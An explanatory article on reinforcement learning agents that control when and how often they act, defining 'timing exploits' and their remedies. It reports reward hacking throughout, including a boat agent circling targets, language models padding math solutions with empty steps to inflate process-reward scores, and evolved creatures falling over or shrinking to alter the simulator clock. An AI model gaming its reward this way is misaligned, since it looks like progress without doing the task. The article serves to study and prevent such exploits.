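# How reinforcement learning agents exploit control over the timing of their actions

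## Decisions, clock time and agents that set their own pace

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting on an environment, such as a video game, a factory simulation or the physical world around a robot. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. Nobody tells it which action was right. Engineers have trained programs this way to play Atari games, to keep four-legged robots on their feet and, more recently, to write code.

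Most reinforcement learning agents decide only what to do, but some also decide when to do it or for how long. The way the score accounts for time then matters, because an agent may be able to raise its score by changing how often it decides, without getting more done. This section begins with the standard model of reinforcement learning, which does not represent clock time.

### The standard model

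The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the state, a description of everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r, given the current state s and action a. "Markov" means that, given s and a, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.

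For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and a map of the dirty tiles. Its actions might be to drive forward, turn or go back to the dock, and its reward might be 1 for each tile it cleans.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, and not just at the next reward. In a task that never ends this sum can grow without limit, so designers usually give later rewards less weight:

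G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its face value.

The subscripts in this formula count steps, not seconds. That is harmless in chess, where a move has the same effect however long the player thinks. For a robot, somebody has to choose how much time separates one step from the next. Karimi, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* that designers usually hold that interval constant because the mathematics has no notion of physical time. Many algorithms also assume that the environment stands still until the action arrives, as De Asis and Sutton (2024) observe in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*. A simulator can pause in this way, but a robot that is falling continues to fall while it computes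 its next action.

A constant interval is also hard to choose. If it is very short, the agent has to make a huge number of decisions that each have almost no visible effect, and learning slows down. If it is long, the agent can't respond to changes between decisions. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that a motor must swing upright and then balance. A few widely spaced decisions are enough to swing it up, but balancing it takes frequent small corrections. The difficulty of choosing one interval is the main reason researchers began to let agents set their own pace.

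### Adding a clock

The semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) keeps states, actions and rewards but lets each action take a variable amount of time. The moments at which the agent observes the environment and chooses its next action are the decision points, t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. The duration of a decision is the clock time until the next one, δₖ = tₖ₊₁ − tₖ. In the definition that Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, use, each pair of state and action has a joint probability distribution over the next state, the reward and the duration:

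P(s′, r, δ | s, a)

The distribution has to be joint because where an action ends and how long it takes can be linked. Suppose the vacuum cleaner heads for its dock. If the door is open, it arrives after 20 seconds, but if the door is shut, it searches for 90 seconds and ends up in the hall. Separate distributions of destinations and durations would lose that link. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026), a study of computer models that run alongside physical equipment, starts from a fixed grid of decision times and describes the semi-Markov version as an extension. Its simpler model is essentially the special case in which destination and duration are independent. The extension allows for actions that take a fixed amount of time, such as a recalibration.

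An ordinary MDP is an SMDP in which every duration equals one. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) places SMDPs between discrete-time MDPs, which reduce time to a count of steps, and continuous-time MDPs, in which the agent observes and acts at every instant. In an SMDP, the world runs continuously, but the agent chooses an action only at decision points.

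Theorists also require that, for some fixed time ε above zero, every action in every state has some chance of lasting longer than ε. Without this condition, an agent could make infinitely many decisions in a finite time, and quantities such as reward per second might have no definite value.

*ChronosPerseus* (2022) addresses semi-Markov problems where the agent cannot see the full state. It splits reward into a lump sum that the agent receives on choosing an action and an amount that builds up at some rate while the action lasts, much as a taxi fare combines a fixed charge at the start with an amount for each minute.

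If all reward flows at a rate r(t), the return becomes an integral:

G = ∫₀^∞ e^(−βt) r(t) dt

The factor e^(−βt) replaces the powers of γ, with clock time t in the exponent. The constant β sets how much the weight shrinks each second. De Asis and Sutton give the example of a robot that samples its sensors every 30 milliseconds, for which a weight that halves every second corresponds to a factor of about 0.98 per step.

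Karimi and colleagues use a standard way of cutting this integral at the decision points. Let Rₖ be the reward that flows during decision k, discounted back to the moment when that decision began. Then

G = Σₖ e^(−βtₖ) Rₖ

and the sum equals the integral wherever the cuts fall. A small calculation confirms it. Let reward flow at 1 per second and let β = 0.1. One action that lasts three seconds earns (1 − e^(−0.3))/0.1 ≈ 2.59. Three actions of one second each earn about 0.952 apiece at their own starting points, and with weights of 1, 0.905 and 0.819 they add up to 2.59 again.

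### Three families of objective

The objective, the quantity the agent should maximise, is chosen separately from the model of the environment. Nearly all objectives in use belong to one of three families. In the formulas below, Rₖ is the reward the agent collects for decision k, and E is the expected value, the average over all random outcomes.

Total reward simply adds up what the agent collects before the task ends, after N decisions:

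J = E[ R₀ + R₁ + … + R_(N−1) ]

It suits tasks with a natural finish, such as one game or one delivery.

Discounted reward gives each decision's reward a weight Dₖ that shrinks as k grows:

J = E[ Σₖ Dₖ Rₖ ]

The weight may depend on the number of decisions so far, Dₖ = γᵏ, or on the time that has passed, Dₖ = e^(−βtₖ). The definition of an SMDP allows either. Bozkurt and colleagues discount by a factor of γ per observation, even though their model records the elapsed time, while Karimi and colleagues discount by elapsed time. In either case, algorithms find good policies using a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it.

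Reward per unit of time, or the reward rate, divides what the agent collects by the time it takes to collect it, in the long run:

ρ = lim_(t→∞) E[ reward collected by time t ] / t

Yu and colleagues use this definition, up to a technicality about when the limit exists. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) writes the rate as expected total reward over many decisions divided by expected total duration, which is equivalent for a fixed policy that keeps returning to the same states. When every duration is one, ρ is the average reward per step. Methods for maximising ρ commonly penalise each action for the time it takes by subtracting ρδ from its reward. The reward rate suits work that goes on indefinitely, such as running a warehouse.

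### How agents come to control timing

The most direct way to give an agent control over timing is to have its policy output a duration with each action. In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) trained such a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. It outputs a joint command and the number of time steps to hold it, and does not run again until those steps are over. Training included a fixed penalty for each decision, which encouraged the controller to hold commands when little was happening. It made 16.7 decisions a second while the robot stood still. When somebody pushed the robot, the rate rose to 50 a second, then fell again once the robot was steady. Across three walking tests on the real robot, the controller earned slightly more task reward than one that always ran at 50 decisions a second, while making less than half as many decisions. The controller of Karimi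 and colleagues chooses its duration from a continuous range of seconds, up to a maximum that the designer sets.

In video games, the same idea usually takes the form of action repetition, where the agent picks an action and how many frames to repeat it for. Programs that play Atari games have long skipped frames, but the designer normally fixes the number in advance. In *TempoRL*, Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021) let the agent choose. One part of their system selects the action, and another uses the state and that action to select how many steps to repeat it for. On a small grid where the agent must walk around a cliff, with repeats of up to seven steps, the system learned to score half the maximum reward 13.6 times faster than the same kind of learner without repetition. In one training set-up, it made about 5 decisions per attempt, compared with 28 for the learner without repetition.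 *Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a separate module to a game-playing agent, which picks the number of frames from a fixed menu.

An agent may also choose a course of action without choosing how long it lasts. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, a sub-policy with an initiation set (the states where it may start) and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it terminates when the door is open. A stiff knob makes it last longer. The agent chooses again only after the option ends, so it influences timing only through which option it picks. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.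 Sutton and colleagues showed that any fixed set of options on top of an MDP forms an SMDP, which is why semi-Markov theory is so common in work on agents that plan at several levels.

For agents that write software, an action can be an entire program. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a language model to solve data-science competition problems by writing code, which the training system then executed. A program that trains a classifier for one pass over the data finishes much sooner than one that makes ten passes. The code the agent writes therefore determines how long the action takes, although the agent never states a duration.

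Thinking also takes time, but in the usual training loop the environment is frozen while the agent computes. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep advancing at a fixed rate while the agent thinks. If a language model doesn't produce an action in time, the game applies a default action. In Snake, for example, the snake keeps going straight. The researchers measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one by one. An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, and 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. An agent that decides how long to reason in such a game is also deciding when to act, even if nobody designed it to control its timing.

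Thinking time fits poorly into a plain SMDP, because the state can change between the observation and the action. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) makes this point about both MDPs and SMDPs. On two robotic tasks, one of them an emergency stop, it had the agent act straight after each observation and do the learning computations afterwards, which shortened the reaction time by roughly the length of those computations. An agent that thinks slowly can still act often. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) runs several copies of the decision process with staggered starting times, so that actions come out at regular intervals even though each one takes a long time to compute. Each action is still delayed, which does harm to the extent that the environment changes unpredictably in the meantime.

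Finally, an agent can influence the clock. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 50 web and game tasks under three rules for how time passes while a model computes. Under the wall clock, the task advances by the time the model takes. Under the paused clock, it does not advance. Under the token clock, it advances by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so a 640-token answer moves the simulated world forward by ten seconds on any hardware. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks under the paused clock, 30% under the token clock and 14% under the wall clock. Tang and colleagues tied time to output deliberately, so that deliberation would use up task time. A designer could also give an agent control over time less deliberately, for example by including a command that pauses a traffic simulator, which would let the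 agent stop the cars while it goes on making decisions.

### Ten decisions or a thousand

In a constructed example, two agents control identical carts that must each roll ten metres along a straight track in ten seconds. Both agents keep the motor at the same constant power throughout. One chooses that power once a second and makes 10 decisions, while the other chooses it every hundredth of a second and makes 1,000. The two carts have the same position and speed at every instant.

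Suppose the designer cares only about what happens on the track, not how much computing the agents use. Which scores should then be equal for the two agents: total reward, discounted reward or reward per second?

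## What counts as exploiting timing

The two agents' carts do the same things at the same moments, so the agents should get equal scores whether the objective is total reward, discounted reward or reward per second. Whether they do depends on how the designer records reward. If the designer gives one point per metre, each agent gets 10 points. If the designer gives one point for every decision an agent makes while its cart is rolling, one agent gets 10 points and the other gets 1,000.

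The measured objective is the score the designer uses to train or judge the agent. The reference objective is what the designer wants, stated as what happens in the environment over clock time. In the example, the measured objective counts decisions, while the reference objective concerns only the cart.

### When two objectives disagree

Reward hacking is the general name for raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A pair of objectives is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

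J_measured(π′) > J_measured(π) and J_reference(π′) < J_reference(π)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

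The score that leaves out only the kitchen is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. But suppose the robot may toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. On average, this policy scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the score ranks the two policies in the opposite order from their worth to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how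 often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. In all other cases, some small change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward function has another reward function that is unhackable with respect to it, ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes between policies. A fixed menu of actions and durations can produce a finite set of policies if the agent doesn't randomise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. The theorem only guarantees that an unhackable reward function exists, and the designer may have picked a different one.

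These theorems compare reward functions under a single discount factor, but a timing fault may lie in the discount or in the division by time. One step of the argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies to any two scores that vary smoothly with the policy. If a small change of policy raises one score and lowers the other, the two scores rank the old and new policies in opposite orders.

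Hackability means that policies that reverse the ranking exist, but Skalse and colleagues stress that an agent may never find them. They also call their own definition arguably too strict.

### When only the timing varies

A retiming changes when or how often the agent makes decisions without changing what happens in the environment. The agent with 1,000 decisions is a retiming of the agent with 10. The reference objective depends only on what happens in the environment, so it is the same for both agents. The definition of hackability therefore doesn't apply, because it requires the reference objective to fall.

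A definition for timing therefore has to include ties. A timing exploit is a use of control over timing that raises the measured objective without raising the reference objective:

J_measured(π′) > J_measured(π) and J_reference(π′) ≤ J_reference(π)

To count as exploiting timing, an agent must control the decision points, the durations or the clock that the objective reads. It must also gain from how the measured objective counts, discounts, divides by or reads time. Without this second condition, exploiting any badly chosen reward would count if the agent could set its own pace.

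Although the cart still arrives in a tie, the extra points give the agent room to do worse. Suppose the agent that decides a hundred times a second cuts the power early, so that its cart stops after nine metres. It still collects hundreds of points, against 10 for the agent that finished the course. The two objectives now rank the policies in opposite orders, which is hacking in the strict sense. In general, if a retiming gains g points, the agent can give up real performance worth almost g points and still score higher than it would have without the retiming.

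In practice, small gains may not matter. For a related problem, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal only if both scores differ by more than a tolerance ε. A designer could likewise ignore retimings that change the score by less than a chosen amount.

Restricting attention to timing also lets designers remove this particular fault without first fully specifying what they want. According to the theorem on stochastic policies, almost no score can be both safe from hacking and different from the true objective, but a score can differ from that objective and still be completely immune to retiming. For example, suppose a score awards one point per metre and the designer also cares about electricity. The agent can hack this score by wasting power, but retiming won't change it, because the cart covers the same distance however often the agent decides.

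### Pure and mixed exploits

In a pure exploit, the same things happen in the environment at the same times, and only the score differs. The carts with 10 and 1,000 decisions are an example. In a mixed exploit, the agent's behaviour also changes, because the objective gives time the wrong weight.

A constructed example of a mixed exploit involves a robot that inspects machine parts. A careful inspection takes 60 seconds and is right 98% of the time, while a quick one takes 36 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The designer gains 1 point from a correct verdict, loses 20 from a wrong one, and wants as many points per hour as possible.

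| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per hour | 60 | 100 |
| Average points per part | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| Points per hour | 34.8 | −5 |
| Score per part after a charge of 2 points a minute | −1.42 | −1.25 |
| Score per part after a charge of 0.58 points a minute | 0 | −0.40 |

Careful inspection is better. Now suppose the designer trains the robot on a fixed batch of parts and subtracts 2 points for every minute to discourage slow work. Quick inspection then scores higher, and the robot hurries through the batch making mistakes. The designer has weighed the mistakes correctly but set the time penalty too high. A minute is worth the 0.58 points that careful inspection earns in it, and with a penalty of that size, hurrying would not raise the robot's score.

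Trading accuracy for speed is not an exploit in itself. If the penalty for a wrong verdict were only 2 points, quick inspection would earn 85 points an hour and careful inspection 56.4, so a robot that hurried would be doing what the designer wants. If the score didn't count mistakes, the robot might also hurry, but that would be ordinary reward hacking. A useful check for mixed cases is to correct the treatment of time without changing the rewards for events, then see whether the bad policy still scores highest.

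### Four retimings to try on an objective

Pure exploits are easier to test for. The designer takes a record of what happened, changes the decisions without changing the events, and recomputes the score. Four changes cover the main possibilities. In the table, the cart starts from rest, runs without friction and reaches ten metres after ten seconds.

| Retiming | Applied to the cart | A score that would change |
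|---|---|---|
| Split an action | Ten one-second commands replace one ten-second command at the same power | One point per decision rises from 1 to 10 |
| Merge actions | One ten-second command replaces ten one-second commands | A charge of 0.1 per decision falls from 1 to 0.1 |
| Insert a decision that does nothing | The agent asks for the battery level while the motor keeps running | One point for each command that runs without an error rises by 1 |
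| Move the moment of sampling | The agent's only speed reading comes after 10 seconds instead of 2.5 | The recorded speed rises from 0.75 to 1.5 metres per second |

In the last row, the cart's average speed is 1 metre per second in both cases, but the agent has doubled its score by choosing when to observe.

Splitting an action is a retiming only if the agent ignores the extra observations it gains and keeps sending the same command. Merging actions is a retiming only if nothing happens in between that the agent would have responded to. For example, the four-legged robot that held its commands for longer while standing still could merge decisions freely until somebody pushed it. If starting an action has a physical effect, such as a motor jerking at each new command, splitting the action changes the environment and the test does not apply.

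Making a decision can also use resources. If computing drains the robot's battery, 1,000 decisions are worse than 10, and the designer should include battery use in the reference objective. A penalty per decision may then be appropriate, even though merging actions changes the score.

An objective can pass all four tests and still allow mixed exploits. The inspection robot's objective, with its penalty of 2 points a minute, is one example. Splitting each inspection into several decisions leaves the total penalty the same because the inspection takes just as long. The tests detect scores that depend on how the agent divides up time, but they can't show whether the penalty per minute is the right size.

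### Working faster, circling and falling over

Some agents raise their score by working faster without exploiting timing. A robot that learns to sort 100 parcels in 40 minutes instead of 50 raises its rate from 2 to 2.5 parcels a minute, and if the designer wants parcels sorted quickly, the reference objective rises too. If the robot still takes 50 minutes but has found a way to make the timer show 40, the measured rate is also 2.5, but the gain is an exploit. To tell the two apart, the designer needs a clock that the robot can't influence. If the designer doesn't care about speed, perhaps because the van leaves at noon regardless, the score rewards speed that nobody needs. The faster robot then meets the definition of a mixed exploit, though a harmless one.

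The best-known case of reward hacking involves careful timing of a different kind. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets but no direct reward for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

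The boat's well-timed arrival at the targets is not a timing exploit. The agent controlled when the boat reached them, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it controlled when or how often it made decisions. Changing only the timing of its decisions would not have helped it either, because a boat steered twice as often along the same path would hit the same targets at the same moments and score the same points.

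The fault lies in what the game rewards. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, meant to make learning easier, that changed the best policy from racing to circling. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the environment contributed, since the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. The paper also reports a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents rewarded for damaging enemy units learned to wait for the enemies' shields to regenerate and then damage them again.

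CoastRunners has some connection to time, because the intended goal was to finish quickly. A large enough penalty for every second before the finish might well have made the agent complete the course. But the penalty would work by giving the agent an incentive to finish, which the original reward lacked.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures are harder to classify. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Sims used simulated evolution in 1994 to design creatures, built from connected blocks, that could move over land. He scored each one on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. To stop this, each simulation had to begin with a period in which a creature could collapse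 before its movement counted.

Falling works largely because the trial is short. Suppose that falling carries a creature five metres. Over ten seconds it averages 0.5 metres per second, which beats a creature walking steadily at 0.3. Over a hundred seconds its average drops to 0.05, and the walker wins. The objective did handle time badly, but the creatures had no control over the length of the trial, so they were exploiting a poorly chosen trial length rather than the timing of their own actions.

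This would become a timing exploit if the creature could end its trial on landing, after two seconds, because its average speed would then be 2.5 metres per second. Scripts that fail immediately to keep their running time short benefit in much the same way. Lehman and colleagues also describe evolved soft robots that gained influence over the clock by shrinking to a few cells, which enlarged the simulator's time step.

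### Failures to learn

An agent can also do badly because of timing without exploiting anything. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates an action value Q(s, a) for each action: the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. It then prefers the action with the highest estimate. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that these values merge as the time step δt shrinks:

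Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

Here V(s) is the value of the state, whatever the agent does next, and O(δt) is a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to the time step. Suppose steering the wrong way loses 2 points per second. The right and wrong actions then differ by about 2 points if each action lasts one second, but by only about 0.02 if each lasts a hundredth of a second. In the second case, a neural network whose estimates are off by 0.1 can't reliably rank the two actions.

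This happens even if the designer scales the reward to the length of the step and discounts by clock time, so the objective is not at fault. Tallec and colleagues tested a related algorithm, DDPG, on simulated robots and other control tasks, adjusting the discount to the step length and putting all returns on a common scale. With smaller steps, performance fell on a four-legged robot and on a running robot called Half-Cheetah, and became more erratic on a pendulum. To fix this, they learned the difference between action value and state value, divided by the time step, (Q − V)/δt, which does not vanish as the step shrinks. This method was fairly robust to step size on the pendulum, the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, but not clearly so on Half-Cheetah.

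The agents in these experiments scored worse, whereas an exploit would have raised their scores. An exploit is harder to distinguish from poor learning when an agent sets its own durations and settles on very long actions. The objective may favour long actions, or the agent may be unable to tell short ones apart. To find out which, the designer can split each long action in a record of the agent's behaviour into short ones and recompute the score. If splitting lowers the score, the objective favours long actions. If the score stays the same, the choice of long actions is not a pure exploit, and poor learning becomes more likely.

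## Reward counted per step and reward sampled at chosen moments

If a score includes a fixed amount for every decision, it depends on how often the agent decides. Designers often add a bonus per step to encourage a robot to stay on its feet, or a penalty per step to encourage it to finish quickly.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step in which it stays upright. If it stands for 10 seconds and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, it earns 100 points. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it earns 1,000 points for standing just as long. A penalty per step favors longer steps instead. If a delivery robot loses 1 point per step on a 10-second trip, it loses 100 points with steps of 0.1 seconds but only 20 with steps of 0.5 seconds.

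Both gains raise the agent's score without improving its behaviour, and like the cart's extra points, they let an agent behave worse and still score higher. If a delivery robot loses one point per step, one that dawdles for 15 seconds in half-second steps loses 30 points, while one that arrives on time but takes shorter steps loses 100.

The remedy is to multiply the amount by the duration of the step. If the designer pays b points per step, N steps earn bN. If the designer pays b points per second instead, the total is

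bδ₀ + bδ₁ + … + bδ_(N−1) = bT

where T is the clock time that the steps cover together. The number of steps has dropped out.

| | Step length | Steps | Total at 1 point per step | Total at 1 point per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing for 10 seconds | 0.1 s | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Standing for 10 seconds | 0.01 s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Trip of 10 seconds | 0.1 s | 100 | −100 | −10 |
| Trip of 10 seconds | 0.5 s | 20 | −20 | −10 |

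Multiplying reward by duration works only for rewards that build up over time. If the delivery robot also earns 5 points for handing over a parcel, the designer should not multiply those points by duration. Otherwise the robot would earn 5 points if the final action lasted one second and 20 if it lasted four, and it would learn to prolong the handover.

### Per-step rewards in standard benchmarks

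Per-step bonuses are common. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, includes a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper that earns 1 point for every time step in which it is "healthy", which roughly means upright. By default a step lasts 0.008 seconds, so ten healthy seconds earn 1,250 points. The step length depends on a setting called frame_skip, the number of 0.002-second simulator frames per action. If the designer lowers it from 4 to 1, the same ten seconds earn 5,000 points.

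Hopper's reward for moving forward has the same property, even though its formula includes the duration of a step. At each step, the environment divides the distance moved by the step's duration to get an average speed, and it adds up these speeds. With a weight of 1, a metre of progress earns 125 points at the default step duration and 500 at the shortest. If each speed were multiplied by the step's duration, a metre would earn 1 point at any setting.

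A Hopper agent can't exploit any of this, because the designer fixes frame_skip before training starts. Methods that let the agent choose how long to repeat an action often avoid the problem by adding up the environment's rewards over the whole time the agent holds the action. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) describes an earlier method, FiGAR, that does this. Apart from the effect of discounting, the agent then collects the same 30 bonuses whether it holds an action for 30 frames or makes 30 separate one-frame decisions. The exploit works only if the reward is given once per decision or the agent can change the length of the underlying frame.

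Park and colleagues multiply reward by step length in their formulation. They note that the standard simulated-robot tasks use steps from 0.008 to 0.05 seconds long. A bonus of 1 per step therefore adds up to 125 points a second in the task with the shortest steps and 20 in the task with the longest.

Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, trained agents on steps of irregular length, ranging on a simulated running robot from about a fifth of the normal length to three times it. Multiplying the reward by elapsed time left standard algorithms performing about as well as before. The environment drew the step lengths at random, so the agents could not gain reward by manipulating them. The result suggests that multiplying does little to improve learning itself, but it doesn't show how much multiplying protects against an agent that chooses its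 own step lengths.

### Language models that add and remove steps

Language models that solve mathematics problems are the best-documented case of agents exploiting a per-step reward. Some developers train these models with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a written solution. The model that writes the solution decides where each step ends. The steps are stretches of text with no duration, but a sum of their scores grows with the number of steps, as the standing robot's bonus does.

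Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to maximize the sum of the scores a process reward model gave its steps, plus a reward for a correct answer. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote some plausible steps, then added steps containing only "ready", "nothing" or an emoji. These empty steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 points each, and the whole solution scored 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 points in the paper's main training runs, so at those scores 25 to 42 empty steps would earn as much. The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 11.2% after one pass through the training data, compared with 30.6% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

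Text has no duration to multiply by, so Gao and colleagues used another method, called Delta, to make the total independent of the number of steps. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns nothing. For five steps that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the plain sum is 4.78, while the Delta rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, which add up to 0.98. The total equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. With Delta the model solved 30.7% of the problems, and with a further method that caps each step's score it solved 31.4%. These changes prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added less than one percentage point to the result of training on correct answers alone.

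Averaging the scores instead creates its own incentives. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the fraction of steps marked correct, and their model learned to break simple operations into many tiny sub-steps. For example, suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, a fraction of 0.75. If the model splits each correct step into three, the fraction rises to 0.9 and the reward rises by 0.06, even though the mistake remains.

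Under a different formula, the same researchers saw a model do the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step. That formula gave each correct step in a solution of K steps a reward of 1/K, so that the total is 1 for any K. But the training method then subtracted the average reward of all steps in a group of solutions. For example, if a group contains two flawless solutions, one with a single step rewarded 1 and one with four steps rewarded 0.25 each, the average over the five steps is 0.4. After subtraction, the short solution totals 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the long one totals 4 × (0.25 − 0.4) = −0.6. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes the same bias and reports a model that ended up writing one step with an enormous number of tokens. A designer who has made the total reward independent of the number of steps still has to check how the training algorithm changes it.

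### Reading the reward at good moments

Multiplying each reward by its step's duration gives the right total if the reward stays constant during the step. If the reward varies, the result depends on when the agent reads it, which the agent can control by choosing its decision points.

Suppose, in a constructed example, that the reward rate at time t is sin(2πt), so that it swings between 1 and −1 once a second. The score reads the rate at the end of each interval and multiplies it by the interval's length. An agent waits 0.25 seconds, until the rate reaches its first peak, and then samples once a second, always at a peak. It records

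0.25 × 1 + 10 × (1 × 1) = 10.25

over 10.25 seconds. The true total is the integral of sin(2πt) over the same period, which is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, because the good and bad halves of each cycle cancel. The agent has done nothing to the environment except look at it at convenient times.

A physical version might be a robot arm that loses points for its distance from a target angle. If the arm swings back and forth across the target and the agent observes it only as it crosses, the recorded error is zero even if the arm never settles.

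This works only if the agent can predict the reward and the intervals are long enough for the reward to change within them. If the rate changes by at most L per second and no interval is longer than δ_max, the recorded total over a time T can differ from the integral by at most L·δ_max·T/2. For the sine wave, L is 2π. With intervals of up to a hundredth of a second, the agent could gain at most about 0.32 points in the 10.25 seconds, compared with the 10.09 it gains above.

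### A better approximation for irregular intervals

De Asis and Sutton examined a related error, which appears when an agent reads its reward only at decision points and discounts by clock time. A Riemann sum approximates the area under a curve by a row of rectangles. The height of each rectangle comes from the curve at one point in the interval, such as its left or right end. The usual return mixes the two ends. It takes the reward from the right end, because the agent receives it together with the next observation, but it takes the discount from the left end, because the first reward gets full weight:

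G = δ₀R₁ + γ^(δ₀) δ₁R₂ + γ^(δ₀+δ₁) δ₂R₃ + …

Here γ is the weight left after one second and R₁ is the reward rate the agent reads at the end of the first interval. Their correction starts discounting one interval earlier, so that both parts come from the right end:

G = γ^(δ₀) δ₀R₁ + γ^(δ₀+δ₁) δ₁R₂ + γ^(δ₀+δ₁+δ₂) δ₂R₃ + …

The right end is the better choice because an exponential curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. The rectangle drawn at the left end's height therefore adds more area than the one drawn at the right end's height leaves out. With a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.25, the true discounted reward for the first second is 0.54, while the left end gives 1 and the right end gives 0.25.

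The correction can change the ranking of policies only if the intervals vary in length, because with equal intervals it multiplies the whole return by a constant. De Asis and Sutton first compared the two formulas by using them to integrate random three-second signals, a million sums of six sine waves and a million sums of six bell curves. They cut each signal into between 5 and 100 intervals and measured the error against a sum over 10,000 intervals. The usual return had the larger average error in every setting, with both equal and random intervals. The gap narrowed as γ approached 1, where the two formulas coincide.

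They then trained an agent to turn a simulated servo motor to a target angle. The intended interval between decisions was 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, but the simulator added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. One interval in a hundred lasted about a second, to imitate a communication failure. Over 100 runs of 25 simulated minutes each, the agent trained on the corrected return never did worse than the one trained on the usual return when both had well-tuned learning rates, and it sometimes did significantly better. Its advantage grew as the interval lengthened. The researchers judged both agents by the true integral, which the simulator could compute because it advanced in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

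All these tests used equal or random intervals, so none of them included an agent that chose its intervals to score well. The correction offers little protection against such an agent. On the sine wave with γ = 0.9, the agent that samples the peaks gets 6.59 under the usual return and 5.95 under the corrected one, while the true discounted integral is still about 0.16.

Even when the reward is constant and has no peaks to sample, changing the timing of actions changes the total under both formulas. The following totals are for a reward of 1 per second that never ends, with γ = 0.25.

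| Interval | Usual return | Corrected return | True integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 1 s | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
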